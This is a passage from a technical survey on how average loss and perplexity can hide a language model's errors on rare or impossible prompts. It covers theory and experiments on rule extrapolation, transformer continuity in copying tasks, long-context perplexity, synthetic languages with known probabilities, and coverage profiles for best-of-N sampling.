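Their argument starts with zero-probability prefixes. The total divergence D leaves out what a model predicts after them, so two models that differ only there have the same expected loss, and no amount of data can separate them. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. Suppose every sequence has two binary tokens and starts with 1. One model predicts that an initial 0 is always followed by another 0, and a second predicts that it never is, but both can match the true process perfectly.

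Reizinger and colleagues use a language defined by two rules. Each string, such as "ab" or "aaabbb", has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no string in the language begins with it. A model could still make the numbers equal by adding "bb", but the loss is the same whichever continuation it predicts.

A low loss does limit how often a model breaks the rules when it writes without a prompt. Let q be the probability that the model generates a valid string. Its probability for any particular valid string is then q times the probability of that string among its valid outputs. Taking q out of the logarithm gives

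D = −ln q + (KL divergence between P and the model's distribution over valid strings).

The last term is never negative, so q is at least e⁻ᴰ. The research note *PCFG vs LLM* derives this bound for any grammar. With D = 0.1, at least 90.5% of the model's unprompted strings are valid, whereas Pinsker's inequality guarantees only about 78%. But neither bound applies when the model is given the prompt "abaa".

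Some impossible prompts still have an obvious continuation. If the training process never produces "aaaaabbbbb", then the prefix "aaaaabb" has zero probability. *PCFG vs LLM* hypothesizes that a well-trained model would still add "bbb".

### Rare prompts and in-context learning

If every prefix has positive probability, D is zero only when Q equals P after every prefix. But training never brings D to exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues call a property of P *ε-non-identifiable* if some model within ε nats of P lacks it. Because the bound D/P(c) is tight, any property that depends on a sufficiently rare prefix is ε-non-identifiable.

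Their example is *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The setting comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual structure of a biography. The concept determines the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves among unseen states and emits a token at each step. The true process P is a mixture over concepts.

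A prompt might consist of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", separated by line breaks. A model identical to P would infer the concept from the examples and answer "Polish". A biography usually goes from a nationality to an occupation, but this prompt goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such unnatural transitions between examples make the prompt rare. Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely answer is correct, given enough examples, if each example provides enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the effect of these transitions.

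Reizinger and colleagues construct a model Q that is close to P but gives the wrong answer:

1. Choose a number of examples n large enough for P to favor the correct answer. Let a₁ be P's probability for that answer and a₂ its probability for the runner-up.
2. Let Q equal P except after prompts with n examples. There, give the correct answer probability (a₁ + a₂ − δ)/2 and the runner-up (a₁ + a₂ + δ)/2, for a very small δ. The runner-up is now the most likely answer.
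3. Calculate the local error. For very small δ, it is at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, after each of these prompts. D is therefore at most 0.69 times their total probability.
4. Bound that probability. A prompt with n examples needs a separator, such as a line break, at n fixed positions. If the chance of a separator at each of them is at most r, whatever came before, the total probability is at most rⁿ.

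So D is at most about 0.69·rⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. With r = 1/2 and 20 examples, D is below 0.0000007 nats. The argument doesn't involve a training sample, so it holds even with unlimited data unless D is exactly zero.

Step 4 needs a separate argument for the concept that the prompt illustrates. The published proof leaves this concept out because any single concept in a continuum has probability zero. That reason doesn't apply to a finite list of concepts. But Xie and colleagues also assume that every transition under this concept has positive probability, so a separator is never certain, and the total probability still shrinks exponentially.

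The constructed failure is mild, because Q fails only on prompts with exactly n examples, and even there it gives the correct answer a probability of nearly 1/2 if P was almost certain of it. D is only slightly larger for a much worse model. If r = 1/2 and Q gives the correct answer a probability of one in five million after every prompt with 20 or more examples, D is still below 0.00003 nats.

### An experiment with strings of a's and b's

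Reizinger and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, on the language of a's and b's. The training set was all 128 valid strings of up to 256 letters. They tested the model on the 256 possible prompts of eight letters. Only five of these, from "aaaaaaaa" to "aaaabbbb", can begin a valid string. For the other 251, they measured how often the completed string had equal numbers of a's and b's.

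They trained two more versions with an additional loss on completions of impossible prompts. These completions left the numbers of a's and b's unequal in one version and made them equal in the other.

| Training | Validation loss | Completions with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Extra completions with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
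| Extra completions with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The result for ordinary training is an average over 20 random seeds. Reizinger and colleagues compare it with zero, the score of an untrained network, but other baselines are higher. Mészáros and colleagues calculate a score of 15.4% for choosing every token at random. A model that always stopped immediately would score 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four a's and four b's. Ordinary training beats both baselines, but by less than the comparison with zero suggests.

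The version with the lowest loss also has the highest score, but the three losses differ by at most 0.0024 nats, and the validation loss includes no impossible prompts.

A completion with unequal numbers isn't an error in the sense of d(c), because P has no continuation after these prompts. People don't agree on how to continue them either. In a small pilot study, Mészáros and colleagues showed 14 people three strings from the language and asked them to complete impossible prompts. In 41.5% of the completions the numbers were equal, and in 62.3% the added part followed the other rule.

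### Other languages and architectures

Mészáros and colleagues repeated the test with six languages and several types of network. The LSTM is an older recurrent design, and the xLSTM is a recent extension of it. Mamba is a newer, attention-free alternative to the transformer. Each language has two rules, and each prompt breaks one of them. The table shows how often the completed string followed the other rule, averaged over five seeds.

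| Language | Random choice | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| a's, then equally many b's | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
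| Paired brackets and parentheses | 12.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The language of a's and b's gives the clearest comparison, because all four networks followed both rules on every valid prompt. Their test losses ranged from 0.019 to 0.022, but their scores on impossible prompts ranged from 29.6% to 65.7%. The transformer had the highest loss and the highest score, so a lower loss did not predict a higher score.

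The transformer's 6.7% on the second language is harder to interpret because the model also followed the rule on only 15.8% of valid prompts, even though its loss was 0.039, compared with 0.037 for the LSTM. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because transformers have difficulty determining whether a count is even.

The scores are the highest each network reached, so they probably overstate the result of a typical training run. They also depend on how the model chooses its output. The transformer did best on most languages when each model always chose its most likely token, but the LSTM did best when the models sampled.

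Mészáros and colleagues also ask what an ideal predictor should do after an impossible prompt. Ordinary Bayesian updating would give the true process zero weight, because that process can't produce the prompt. They propose a variant of Solomonoff's predictor that updates its weights on the training data but not on the prompt. Candidates that differ only after impossible prompts fit the training data equally well, however much there is, so their relative weights stay at their prior values, which are higher for simpler candidates. The variant is uncomputable, but they found signs of a similar preference in a transformer learning the language of a's and b's. It first favored strings that follow the simpler rule, with all the a's before the b's, and only later favored strings that follow both rules.

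### Why confident copying forces failures nearby

Reizinger and colleagues show that a bad model can exist. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that any model of a common type that is confident on certain inputs fails on others. The proof builds on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025).

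The theorem covers *compact decoder-only transformers*. In a decoder-only transformer, the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. "Compact" means that the numbers encoding a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, as they do in most current designs. For any tolerance ε, the theorem guarantees a fraction δ above zero that depends on the model and ε but not on the length of the prompts. If two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's probability for any next token differs by at most ε between them.

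The reason is that attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, computes a weighted average over the positions so far. Because its inputs are bounded, no token's weight can be many times larger than another's, so in a text of n tokens each weight is of order 1/n. Changing a few tokens therefore barely changes the average. Early positions are an exception, because one change can strongly affect an average over only a few tokens. But they make up a small fraction of a long text, so they have little effect on later averages. Pasten and colleagues carry this argument through the network layer by layer.

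Veličković and colleagues apply the theorem to copying. A model reads a string of N bits and a stop symbol, then has to reproduce the string. Suppose it copies a string α correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 0.9. Let δ be the value the theorem gives for ε = 0.3, let N be larger than 1/δ, and let β be α with one bit flipped. While the model copies β, its input differs from the input for α in only one position, so it still gives each bit of α a probability of at least 0.6. If it always chooses the more likely bit, it writes α instead of β.

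This error has almost no effect on the log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token. Suppose the model gives the bits of α a probability of 0.999 each. Its loss on β is about 0.001 nats at every bit except the flipped one, where it is about 6.9 nats. The average falls from 0.0079 nats for a string of 1,000 bits to 0.0011 nats for 100,000 bits, because the flipped bit adds the same amount to the total loss at every length. If the model copies α with complete certainty, and a cap limits the loss on any single token, the average for β tends to zero as N grows.

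Sampling doesn't help much. When asked to copy β, the model writes all 1,000 bits of α at least 90% of the time if its error probability per bit, including ε, is at most 0.0001. It therefore copies β correctly at most 10% of the time.

Such failures can be common as a group, even though each particular string is extremely rare. By the same argument, any two strings that the model copies confidently must differ in more than a fraction δ of their bits. If δ were 0.01, the model could confidently copy at most about one in 8 trillion of all 1,000-bit strings. A test on random strings that checked each copy in full would easily reveal the failures.

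The theorem doesn't give a value for δ. If δ is below 1/N for the lengths used in practice, the theorem doesn't cover even a one-bit change. Pasten and colleagues also note ways to avoid its assumptions, such as scaling attention by the logarithm of the text's length. It is an open question whether a compact transformer could get around the theorem by writing out more reasoning steps as the input grows.

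### Tests of continuity and copying

Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to copy strings of up to 16 bits. They then compared its outputs for a string of zeros and a string of zeros with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the output distributions and log-perplexities for the two became more alike, and the probability the model gave to the final 1 fell sharply. For strings of more than 16 bits, poor generalization to lengths not seen in training may have contributed.

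Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, showed the same trends when asked to copy the strings, but the results are noisy. Gemma can output many tokens besides 0 and 1, and it counts poorly, so it sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its answer too early. This distorted the probabilities and perplexities at some lengths. Copying a long run of zeros also requires counting, so the test doesn't separate the effect of continuity from Gemma's known weakness at counting.

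Pasten and colleagues tested continuity in several language models with a prompt of 190 zeros. Changing one symbol at random never changed a model's most likely next token. But 0 is a reasonable continuation with or without the change, so this isn't evidence of an error.

Pasten and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which the correct answer does change. They used 100 Python functions, each paired with a copy in which one replaced token causes a syntax error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer for 21% of the pairs and phi-4 for none. Continuity is not the only possible explanation, because a model may simply be bad at finding syntax errors, and larger Gemma 3 models did better than smaller ones. There is stronger support in another result. The theorem does not apply to a model whose attention is scaled by the logarithm of the length, and adding this scaling made the model's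 predictions markedly more sensitive to changes in the string of zeros.

### How averages over long texts hide important tokens

In ordinary text, too, a few tokens can determine whether a model has succeeded. *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a model has to find a number in one line of a long document. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, which a model can predict without finding the line. For the two models examined, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy as the documents got longer, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to accuracy.

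This explains how a model that can't use distant text can still have low perplexity. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts.

Fang and colleagues propose a measure called *LongPPL*, which scores only the tokens that depend on distant context. To find them, a separate evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from a short stretch before it, such as the last 64 tokens. LongPPL keeps a token if the full text raises its log-probability by more than a threshold and the evaluator predicts it reasonably well from the full text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from the full text, so such tokens have little weight in an ordinary average.

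Across nine models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, while ordinary perplexity had a correlation of −0.18. On two other benchmarks, the correlations were −0.86 and −0.84 for LongPPL and slightly positive for ordinary perplexity.

LongPPL requires a capable evaluator, and Fang and colleagues found that it couldn't distinguish between models when each one served as its own evaluator. It leaves out tokens that the evaluator predicts badly even with the full text, so it can miss failures that the evaluator shares. It is also designed for long texts. On short chains of reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. LongPPL is still an average, so one wrong token among many important ones can have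 little effect on it, as with ordinary perplexity.

Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is a problem, and they also object to the loss itself because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, one model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and is right half the time. Its average loss is 0.71 nats. A second model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, but its average loss is higher, at 0.76 nats. The second model would need an accuracy above 72% to have the lower loss. This objection matters to someone who wants the most accurate answers, but a heavy penalty for misplaced confidence is appropriate for someone who needs correct probabilities, which the local error measures.

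This conflict appeared in a transformer trained to determine the parity of bitstrings, when versions saved every 100 training steps were compared. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

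### What ordinary training finds

Reizinger and colleagues accept that proving a bad model exists doesn't show that training will produce it. To get a network that never made the numbers of a's and b's equal, they had to add training data designed for that purpose. Large language models do learn from examples in their prompts, although a low loss doesn't guarantee it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

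There is evidence that this bias often helps. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, those trained in the ordinary way did better on later tasks than those trained adversarially. Results also tended to improve when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. In experiments on artificial data, Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

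But ordinary training doesn't always produce the same behavior. In the experiment with a's and b's, scores ranged from 33.9% to 62.9% across runs that differed only in random seed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a sharper split among 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fit two possible rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "the dog has eaten" into "has the dog eaten?". For "the dog that can bark has eaten", the main-clause rule gives "has the dog that can bark eaten?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "can the dog that bark has eaten?".

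All 79 networks had perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training. On sentences that distinguish the rules, they formed two clusters, one for each rule. Nobody had deliberately trained any of them to favour the wrong rule, and no test on sentences like the training data could have shown which networks had learned it.

The experiments with a's and b's and with questions use prompts that the training process never produces. They show that ordinary training can leave behaviour on such prompts undetermined, but they don't measure how often training leaves a large local error after a rare prefix that can occur. The proof about in-context learning covers prefixes that can occur, but its model is a theoretical construction.

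The objection about training does not apply to the copying theorem, because the theorem holds for every setting of a compact transformer's parameters. If two strings are long enough and differ in a single bit, no training method can produce a compact transformer that confidently copies both. How long the strings must be for a model in actual use is still unknown.

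## Experiments in which the true probabilities are known

Researchers can compare a model with the true probabilities directly if they generate the text themselves. They choose a process P whose probabilities a program can compute, train a model Q on text sampled from P, and compare the two on fresh samples. Because the models are trained in the ordinary way and most of the tests use text that P can produce, these experiments can show how error depends on rarity in practice, which the constructed counterexamples could not.

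### A language model as the true process

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) studied how well models estimate the probabilities of rare sentences. Almost every sentence is improbable, but together such sentences make up much of a language's total probability, forming the *heavy tail* of the distribution. Using the Good–Turing method on web text, they estimated that even after 10 million samples, the next run of three or more tokens still has a substantial chance of being new.

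The true process is a GPT-2-medium, an early transformer language model, trained from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text. Sentences sampled from it form an artificial language with exactly known probabilities. In this language, "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million, and a 13-word sentence about fisheries about 10⁻¹⁸.

They then trained new models on 1 million sampled sentences and tested them on another 500,000. The models were two sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM. The error on a sentence x was

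error(x) = ln Q(x) − ln P(x),

which is negative when the model underestimates the sentence's probability.

All the models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. The second result is more informative, because some underestimation is inevitable. The mean error over sentences drawn from P is −D, where D is the total divergence, so it is negative for any imperfect model. Even if a model gives a group of sentences the right total probability, its mean error on the group is negative unless it also divides that probability correctly among them.

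Rare sentences tend to be long, and errors add up over tokens, which could explain why models make larger errors on rare sentences. To test this, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by the sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so length explains only part of the effect.

GPT-2-medium is large enough to reproduce the true probabilities exactly, because it has the same design as the generator. Its remaining error must therefore come from limited data or from training that doesn't find the right parameters. After about five passes through the data, its estimates were almost perfect for both common and rare training sentences. On the test sentences, the error never reached zero, and the gap between common and rare sentences stayed about the same.

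LeBrun and colleagues trained GPT-2-medium on 30 million sentences, with a fresh sample of 500,000 in each round. Its perplexity on validation sentences was 21.6, compared with 25.4 for the model trained on 1 million. The underestimation shrank at first as the training data grew, but for most of the distribution it then leveled off above zero. The errors of a larger GPT-2 and the LSTM also leveled off, with the LSTM's remaining higher. Models pretrained on ordinary text showed the same pattern. The plateau may depend on how the models were trained, since some setting of GPT-2-medium's weights would give the true probabilities exactly.

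### Where the missing probability goes

A model's probabilities add up to 1, so if it underestimates some sentences it must overestimate others. LeBrun and colleagues found no overestimation among the most common sentences. They then made up to 30 successive random edits to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This gave 15 million sequences, most of them ungrammatical.

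The GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million sentences underestimated the probabilities of intact sentences. As damage to the sentences increased, its estimates became accurate and then too high. It also overestimated the probabilities of strings of randomly chosen tokens. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model's estimate is too high or too low. When two sequences have the same small probability under P, the model tends to underestimate the one that P typically produces and overestimate the damaged one.

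These results are for whole sentences, not single prefixes. The error on a sentence is the sum of the errors at each token, so positive and negative errors can cancel. A total of −10 nats could come from one very bad prediction or from 20 predictions each off by 0.5 nats. Each term also measures the error only on the token that actually came next, whereas d(c) averages over all possible next tokens.

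### The error after each pair of words

Zucchet and colleagues measured the error after individual contexts, using a much simpler process. They took the 2,000 most frequent words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and counted how often each word follows each pair of words. Their process draws each new word according to these counts, so it is a Markov chain of order 2. It has about 1.1 million contexts with known next-word distributions.

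Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 layers and 4 million parameters on 98 million tokens of this text. That is an average of about 90 training tokens and fewer than 4 parameters per context, although the common pairs account for most of the tokens. Because the model also uses the words before each pair, its prediction after the same pair can vary, so they averaged the local error over every occurrence of the pair in fresh text.

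Error was higher for word pairs that occurred less often in the training text. Among equally frequent pairs, it was higher for those with a larger effective support size, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. A rare pair that is almost always followed by the same word can be easier to learn than a more common pair with dozens of continuations.

The model consistently gave some probability to words that never follow the pair, so its predictions were more spread out than the true distributions. If a share m of the probability goes to impossible words, the local error is at least −ln(1 − m), so an error of 0.5 nats means that at most 39% went to them. Even small shares add up when the model writes text. If 1% goes to impossible words at every step, about 18% of 20-word passages will contain at least one. This could help explain why LeBrun and colleagues found too much probability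 on damaged sentences.

### Changing one factor at a time

To find the cause of these errors, Zucchet and colleagues changed one factor at a time. For each version of the model, they fitted the log of the local error as a linear function of log frequency and log effective support size. They then compared the combinations of frequency and support size at which the fitted error was 0.5 nats.

| What they changed | Range | Contexts that improved |
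|---|---|---|
| Model size | Layer width from 32 to 1,024 | All about equally, with little further gain in the largest models |
| Length of training | 356 to 12,000 steps | All about equally |
| Size of the embedding that enters the final layer | 32 to 1,024 numbers | Mainly those with many plausible next words |
| Training target | One sampled next word, or the full true distribution | Mainly those with many plausible next words |

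The largest models probably gained little because they trained for no longer than the others. In the embedding experiment, sizes above 256 couldn't help, because the rest of the network supplied only 256 numbers.

Training on the full next-word distribution, instead of on sampled words, separates sampling error from the model's other errors. In normal training, each occurrence of a context provides only one of the words that could follow. One occurrence is enough if only one word is possible, but if 50 words are equally likely, it takes about 225 occurrences on average for each to appear at least once. Training on the full distribution removes this sampling error. It helped with contexts that have many plausible next words and made almost no difference for those with one.

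### How many contexts a model can store

Zucchet and colleagues explain the role of support size with a simplified model of the final layer. This layer multiplies a context's embedding of h numbers by an h × d table of weights to get a score for each of the d words in the vocabulary.

Suppose the layer has to store n contexts, each followed by one of k equally likely words, and the embeddings are random. The argument has four steps:

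1. For each context, add a pattern to the weights that raises the scores of its k words when the input is that context's embedding. The final weights are the sum of all n patterns.
2. Given one of these contexts, its own pattern raises the scores of the right words by 1.
3. The other patterns add noise, because random embeddings overlap slightly. The overlap between two embeddings has mean zero and variance 1/h.
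4. A given word belongs to about nk/d of the patterns, so the variance of the noise in its score is about nk/(hd).

The right words stand out only while the noise is small compared with 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of contexts that the layer can store is therefore proportional to

hd / k,

the number of weights divided by the support size. With h = 256 and d = 2,000, the layer has 512,000 weights. If each context has one possible next word, storing 5,120 contexts gives a noise variance of 0.01. If each has ten, the noise reaches the same level with only 512 contexts.

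A better way of choosing the weights wouldn't change this relationship much, because Zucchet and colleagues prove an upper limit on capacity for any final layer of this kind that also falls as 1/k, up to logarithmic factors. Under one of their definitions, contexts count as stored only if their local errors are all below the same ε, so capacity is the number of contexts that can have a pointwise guarantee at once.

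The calculation treats contexts as unrelated, but a real network can give similar contexts similar embeddings and store what they share only once. The result also concerns only the final layer. Zucchet and colleagues expect it to extend to whole networks because earlier work found that a whole network's capacity is also proportional to its number of parameters.

The embedding size h imposes a separate limit. Even with ideal embeddings, h must be at least 2k for the final layer to represent every possible set of k equally likely next words, so 256 numbers are enough for up to 128 words. With slightly imperfect embeddings, the required size is larger but still roughly proportional to k.

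### Why the average hides the error on rare contexts

The same simplified model predicts that, late in training, the error after a context with k possible next words is about k/t, where t is the amount of training on that context. A context with ten possible next words therefore has about ten times the error of a context with one, with the same amount of training.

If t is proportional to the context's frequency P(c), which here is the frequency of the word pair, then d(c) is proportional to k/P(c). Rare contexts then have larger errors than common ones with the same k but add no more to the average, as in the sample-size theorem for Markov chains.

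This prediction depends on the simplified model. In the transformer, longer training lowered the error about equally for all support sizes, as the formula for late training predicts. The theory also predicts an early phase in which the model learns contexts with many possible next words more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues saw no sign of this phase, probably because even their shortest run had passed it. They report a similar relationship between error and support size in the OLMo-2 language models, which are covered with the measurements on natural text.

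### Two results about entropy that seem to conflict

LeBrun and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They created four versions of their artificial language by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the generator spreads probability over the next token, and trained a GPT-2-medium model on 1 million sentences from each version. Perplexity on validation sentences ranged from 11.6 at the lowest temperature to 290.7 at the highest. For almost any given sentence probability, the models had smaller errors on the languages with higher entropy.

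But Zucchet and colleagues compare contexts that occur equally often, while LeBrun and colleagues compare sentences with equal probabilities. A typical sentence with probability e⁻⁶⁰ has about 24 tokens at a perplexity of 11.6 and about 11 at a perplexity of 290.7, so the sentence from the low-entropy language has more than twice as many tokens over which errors can add up. This may not explain the whole difference, but a larger error on the whole sentence is compatible with a smaller error per token.

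### The coverage profile

LeBrun and colleagues measured an error for each sentence, but D records only the mean. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the full distribution of these errors. They draw a prompt from a fixed distribution and an answer y from the true process, then compare the probabilities that P and Q give to the whole answer. The *coverage profile* is

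Cov_N = probability that P(y | prompt) / Q(y | prompt) ≥ N.

For example, Cov₁₀₀ = 0.02 means that 2% of true answers have a ratio of at least 100, so the model gives them at most a hundredth of their true probability. Lower values are better. The mean of the logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence between P and Q over whole answers, averaged over prompts, and is written D here, as for whole texts.

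Two models with the same D can have very different coverage profiles. In the earlier example of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and a slightly biased model, D is about 10 nats, and about 88% of true sequences have a ratio of at least 100. A second model is nearly perfect except on a group of sequences with total probability 0.001, to which it gives e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times their true probability. Its D is also about 10 nats, but its Cov₁₀₀ is only 0.1%.

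D still limits coverage. For N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ D / ln(N/e).

To derive the bound, let r be the ratio P/Q for an answer drawn from P. The quantity ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, and it increases with r when r is above 1. Its mean is at most D because the mean of 1/r is at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives a slightly stronger version of the bound, with ln N − 1 + 1/N in the denominator.

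The bound can be very close to the true value. Suppose an answer has probability 0.01 and the model gives it 0.0001. Then D is about 0.0362 nats, and the bound for N = 100 is 1.004%, compared with a true value of 1%.

It is much less useful for long answers, because D grows with length. With D = 10, N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to guarantee a coverage failure rate of at most 10%.

### Good coverage when the divergence is infinite

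Coverage can be good even when D gives no useful limit. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a process that has two possible answers and a model that copies their frequencies from the training data. Suppose the answer is "no" with probability 0.0001 and "yes" otherwise, and there are 10,000 training examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them is "no", in which case the model gives "no" probability zero and D is infinite. This can happen at any sample size, so the expected value of D is always infinite.

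But Cov_N is only 0.0001 in that case, because the missing answer is rare. With much more data, the model's estimate for "no" is almost certainly at least half the true value, and then no answer has a ratio above 2. In general, the coverage failure rate is at most of order 1/n for n examples, with a factor that depends on the required confidence. This bound is reassuring about typical answers, but the first model will still never give "no" to someone who needs that answer.

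Chen and colleagues extend this result to models trained by maximum likelihood, which chooses the candidate that gives the training data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest next-token loss. If the true process is among the candidates, the bound on Cov_N falls with the amount of data and rises with the complexity of the set of candidates, but has no separate factor for answer length. By contrast, for some simple sets of candidates, D is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4 for some true process in the set, where H is the answer length. This holds for any method of choosing the candidate.

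Every training example with a ratio above N puts a candidate more than ln N nats behind the true process. A candidate with many such examples can't make up the difference on the others, so it won't have the highest likelihood. This holds whether each of those examples puts it behind by slightly more than ln N nats or by thousands, although the size of the gap greatly affects D.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best candidate. For a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent with one pass through the data can produce coverage that does get worse with length. Rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

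They also tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes between the start and the goal. In 5% of the graphs, half of these layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the rule for choosing was too difficult for the model to learn. At the end of training, D grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage profile didn't. A model that guesses at each choice loses 2.8 nats on a difficult graph with 8 layers and 8.3 nats on one with 24, but difficult graphs make up 5% of the total in both cases.

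### When D improves and coverage gets worse

In another experiment on graphs, D and coverage moved in opposite directions. Each graph had eight layers of four numbered nodes, and two of the layers offered a choice between an odd and an even node. In 90% of the graphs, the correct path took odd nodes in odd-numbered layers and even nodes in even-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it did the reverse. The prompt contained enough information to identify the type of graph, but learning to extract it was too hard for the model.

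The model first trained on an equal mixture of these two types and a third, then on the 90–10 mixture. During the second stage, D fell steadily, while the coverage profile improved and then got worse. Chen and colleagues report that coverage was best when the model did equally well on both types, and that the model then lowered D by favoring the common type at the expense of the other.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model always finds both candidate paths but can't determine which is correct. In the table, it assigns a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9 to the path that is correct for the common type, and the rest to the other path.

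| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Cov₅ | 0% | 10% |
| Correct with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| At least one correct in five attempts | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| The same, for the less common type only | 96.9% | 41.0% |

The second model has a lower D and is more often right on the first attempt. But the first model is better for someone who can make five attempts and recognize a correct answer, especially if their graph is of the less common type.

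### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

In *best-of-N sampling*, the model generates N answers and a scoring program picks the best. It works well for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The coverage profile was designed to predict how well this method works.

If the model gives a good answer one hundredth of its true probability, it needs about 100 times as many attempts as the true process to produce it. Chen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for scores between 0 and 1. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M·ln(1/ε), then the average score of the best of N answers is at most Cov_M + ε below the average score of a single answer from the true process. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 921 attempts.

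Good coverage is also necessary if the method has to work for every scoring rule. For any N, there is a rule under which the best of N answers from the model falls short of a single answer from the true process, on average, by at least half of Cov₂ₙ, the coverage profile at 2N. This rule gives a score of 1 to every answer whose probability under the model is at most 1/(2N) of its true probability, and 0 to the rest. In N attempts, the model produces an answer that scores 1 at most half as often as the true process does in a single attempt.

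In the experiment with two types of graph, D and the coverage profile predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but the coverage profile was the better predictor with many. The saved version of the model with the lowest D may therefore not be the one most likely to succeed when many attempts are allowed.

The coverage profile depends on P, the true distribution, so researchers can't compute it for ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the candidate models with each other. For each pair of models, their method counts the test examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. A candidate's score is its highest count against any rival, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the graph experiment, this method selected better versions for best-of-N sampling than selecting by D.

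The coverage profile is still an average over prompts, so it is as uninformative as D about a single rare prompt. Even if Cov₁₀₀ is only 0.1%, the model could cover none of the true answers to a prompt that occurs with probability one in a million, and 100 attempts at that prompt might not produce one good answer.

### What artificial languages leave out

The three sets of experiments measure different things.

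| | LeBrun and colleagues | Zucchet and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process | A GPT-2-medium | Word counts from simple stories | Rules for finding paths in graphs |
| What they compare | Probabilities of whole sentences | Next-word distributions after word pairs | Probabilities of whole answers |
| Main obstacle to a perfect model | Limited data and imperfect training | Limited data, training and model size | Rules that are too hard to learn |
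| Main result | Larger errors on rarer sentences | Larger errors on rarer pairs and on pairs with more plausible next words | D can improve while coverage gets worse |

Only the experiment with word pairs measures the local error directly, but its contexts are very short. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses a process in which the next-token distribution depends on the previous 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 1,024, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible contexts, so a model can't learn them one by one. A fixed random formula gives the exact distribution after each context, so the local error can be computed at every one. A small transformer can represent this formula perfectly, which rules out model size as a cause of error, as in the experiment by LeBrun and colleagues.

 

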